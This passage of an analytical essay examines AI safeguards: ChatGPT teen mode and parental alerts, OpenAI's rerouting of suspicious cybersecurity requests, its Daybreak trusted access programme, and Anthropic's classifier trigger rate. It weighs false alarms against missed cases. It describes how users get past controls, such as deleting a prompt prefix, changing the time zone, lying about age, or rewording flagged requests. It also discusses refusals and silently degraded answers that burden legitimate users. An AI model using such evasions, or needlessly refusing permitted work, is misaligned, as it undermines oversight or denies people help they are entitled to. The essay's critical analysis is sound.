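The researchers acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so teen mode may not have caused the differences. They could have checked this by sending the same prompts from adult accounts in both rounds. If adult accounts had also lost the hotlines, a model change would be the more likely explanation.

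The study also needed adult accounts to measure the treatment effect of flagging a teenager, which is the difference between teen mode and adult ChatGPT. The accounts in the first round already had OpenAI's earlier protections for minors, so the test compares an old version of the intervention with a new one. For instance, ChatGPT refused all of the romantic and sexual role-play prompts both before and after the launch. That is reassuring, but the study did not test how ChatGPT would have responded to the same teenager on an adult account.

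Parental alerts are the part of teen mode most like monitoring. OpenAI can notify a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's when its systems detect a high-risk situation. The researchers created more than a dozen new linked accounts and had explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. They received no alerts. OpenAI then told them that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Only some of the accounts had been linked that long, so only their results test whether the system recognises a crisis.

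In the longer tests, alerts did arrive, but rarely. Before the launch, an account sent 541 prompts that called for a crisis resource, and the parent received two alerts, one three days after the first such prompt. After the launch, another account sent 251 such prompts, and the parent again received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a single conversation is. If so, the alerts would miss a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework and then mentions suicide for the first time.

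Teenagers can easily get around some of the other controls. Parents can set hours during which new chats start in a tutoring mode, but the teenager can leave it by deleting a prefix from the message. Teenagers can get around a parent's block on night-time use by changing the device's time zone. They can also avoid teen mode altogether by giving a false age at sign-up, unless the age model detects it. Munro's model predicts such low-effort responses when the people a rule targets control the features it uses.

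OpenAI disputes the findings and says the testing did not reflect how its safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article. The institute let OpenAI check a draft for factual errors. It states on the summary page of *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) that its funders include makers of some of the products it evaluates.

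Ineffective protections can weaken the case for age prediction more than an inaccurate classifier can. Suppose, again with invented figures, that teen mode prevents 6 units of harm for each minor and burdens every user in it by 1 unit. If the model flags 90 minors and 90 adults, the net gain is 90 × (6 − 1) − 90 × 1 = 360 units. The gain would fall to 270 if the model flagged twice as many adults, and to 90 if teen mode prevented half as much harm.

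### Rerouting suspicious cybersecurity work

For cybersecurity, the features are signs of suspicious activity in the user's requests. When OpenAI released its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, automated classifiers flagged requests that looked risky and sent them to an older model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI said it expected this to affect "a very small portion of traffic". The name of the model that answered appeared in the request logs, and users could report mistakes through a feedback command.

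OpenAI's checks could apply to a whole account as well as to a single request. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a post on a personal blog, explains that after repeated flags OpenAI could reroute everything a user sent until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. The post also links to dozens of reports of false alarms from developers doing ordinary work. As with the age complaints, these reports can't be turned into a false alarm rate.

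OpenAI said that it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks in most cases. The difference is large for legitimate users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of an ordinary developer's requests, request-level checks deny the developer the better model for one request in 200. With account-level checks that restrict the whole account after three flags, about 8% of such developers would lose the better model completely within 200 requests. A security researcher with 5% of requests flagged would almost certainly be restricted within 200 requests.

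Account-level checks have an advantage against misuse, because an attacker who gets a weaker model for only one request can reword it and try again. Several flags are also better evidence than one, unless the same innocent habit caused them all. A provider that moves to request-level checks gives up some of that evidence so that a few legitimate users don't bear most of the burden.

The move seems incomplete. A current OpenAI help page tells users that a thumbs-down on a response does not immediately remove account-level checks, and advises them to contact support if the checks repeatedly block legitimate requests. For customers who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns that suspicious activity above certain thresholds may lead to temporary limits on access while the company reviews it.

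### What an identity check gives back

Security professionals who want fewer refusals can apply to OpenAI's trusted access programme, now called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks on a client's systems and other advanced work. Individuals can currently apply only for Blue. Red is for approved organisations, apart from a few existing exceptions.

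An individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and pass an identity check. OpenAI also requires a physical security key and stricter login rules, under which a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently. Existing individual members had to meet these requirements by October 1, 2026. The programme is unavailable in some regions, and an independent researcher with little money can fail to qualify without having done anything suspicious.

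Appeals are limited too. If someone fails verification, OpenAI may offer another attempt, but its support staff cannot override the decision or give details of the checks behind it. OpenAI has also removed some people from Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. It did not say how many people this affected.

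Approved applicants may get less than they expect, because Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports an internal test of how often models complete advanced cybersecurity requests, such as finding a way around a login system.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
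|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

On these requests, Daybreak Blue makes almost no difference. The test is a little unfair because OpenAI intends Blue for defensive work, for which there are no comparable figures. But a self-employed penetration tester needs help with exactly the tasks in the test, and passing the identity check open to them does not get them that help. When a provider estimates the burden of its safeguards, it should not assume that an identity check restores a legitimate user's access.

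The 95% figure is the closest thing to a published effect for any of these programmes, but like the refusal rates in laboratory tests, it does not show whether the answers did good or harm.

### Anthropic's trigger rate

Anthropic has a similar route for security professionals, the Cyber Verification Program, which is divided into tiers as of October 2026. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the safety classifier on Claude Fable 5 triggered a switch to a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions on average in Anthropic's early data.

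This is a trigger rate, so it includes correct interventions as well as mistakes. If the classifier interrupts fewer than 5% of sessions, it must wrongly interrupt fewer than 5%, but most of its interruptions could still be mistakes. If one session in 1,000 involved real misuse and the classifier caught every case, a 5% trigger rate would mean that 98% of the interruptions were needless. The trigger rate does not measure how much misuse the classifier misses.

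The average interruption rate across all sessions can also be low when a few people are interrupted very often. If 4% of sessions were security work and the classifier interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still be below 5%. A provider could publish a separate rate for its verified security professionals, since it already knows who they are.

Tech Jack Solutions also reports that, before June 11, 2026, the Fable 5 classifier made the model less effective on flagged requests without telling the developer. A developer who got a poor answer could not have known there was anything to appeal, so complaints and appeals from that period would understate the number of false alarms even more than usual.

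### What an outsider would need to calculate regret

An outsider needs to know how often each kind of mistake happens and how much harm it does to work out the regret of any of these rules. The table lists what is public about the programmes described here.

| Information needed | Age prediction | Cybersecurity checks |
|---|---|---|
| Features the rule uses | Main signals, without their weights | Described only as signs of suspicious activity |
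| Share of users or sessions restricted | Not published | Under 5% of sessions for Fable 5 |
| Legitimate users restricted | Not published | Not published |
| Minors or misusers missed | About 12% at one point, from a press report | Not published |
| Number of appeals and their results | Not published | Not published |
| Errors by group | Not published | Not published |
| Harm prevented by the intervention | Not published | Not published |
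| Burden on the people restricted | Not published | Not published |

Providers have a good reason to keep some of this secret, because exact weights would help people evade the rule. That reason does not apply to error rates, since a teenager who learns that the age model misses 12% of minors still does not know how to evade it.

The harm prevented is the hardest item to estimate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a treatment effect for these interventions, or to assign them at random. OpenAI does have the means to run comparisons, since it already tests variations on live conversations. During one of the institute's simulated psychosis conversations, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two responses the user preferred.

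OpenAI could have run a much safer experiment when it launched teen mode. It introduced the features gradually, over an expected period of about two weeks. If it had randomized the order of accounts, it could have compared teenagers who already had the features with those still waiting, and nobody would have lost protection they would otherwise have had. Two weeks is too short to measure rare harms, but it is long enough to count how often teenagers in a crisis were referred to help.

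A second comparison is possible when users with a verified date of birth turn 18 and their accounts leave teen mode. Users change little in a week, so a change in outcomes at that point would mostly reflect the loss of the protections. OpenAI may already hold the records needed for this comparison, but the result would apply to users close to 18 and might be very different for 13-year-olds.

Public figures allow only part of the calculation for age prediction. The Youth AI Safety Institute cites OpenAI's claim of more than a billion weekly users. If 100 million of them are teenagers, roughly 900 million are adults, and each percentage point of false alarms would put about 9 million adults in teen mode. The 12% miss rate would leave up to 12 million minors out of it. To weigh these errors against each other, an outsider would need the false-alarm rate, the harm that teen mode prevents for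 a typical minor, and a judgement about how many adults it is acceptable to restrict to prevent that harm.
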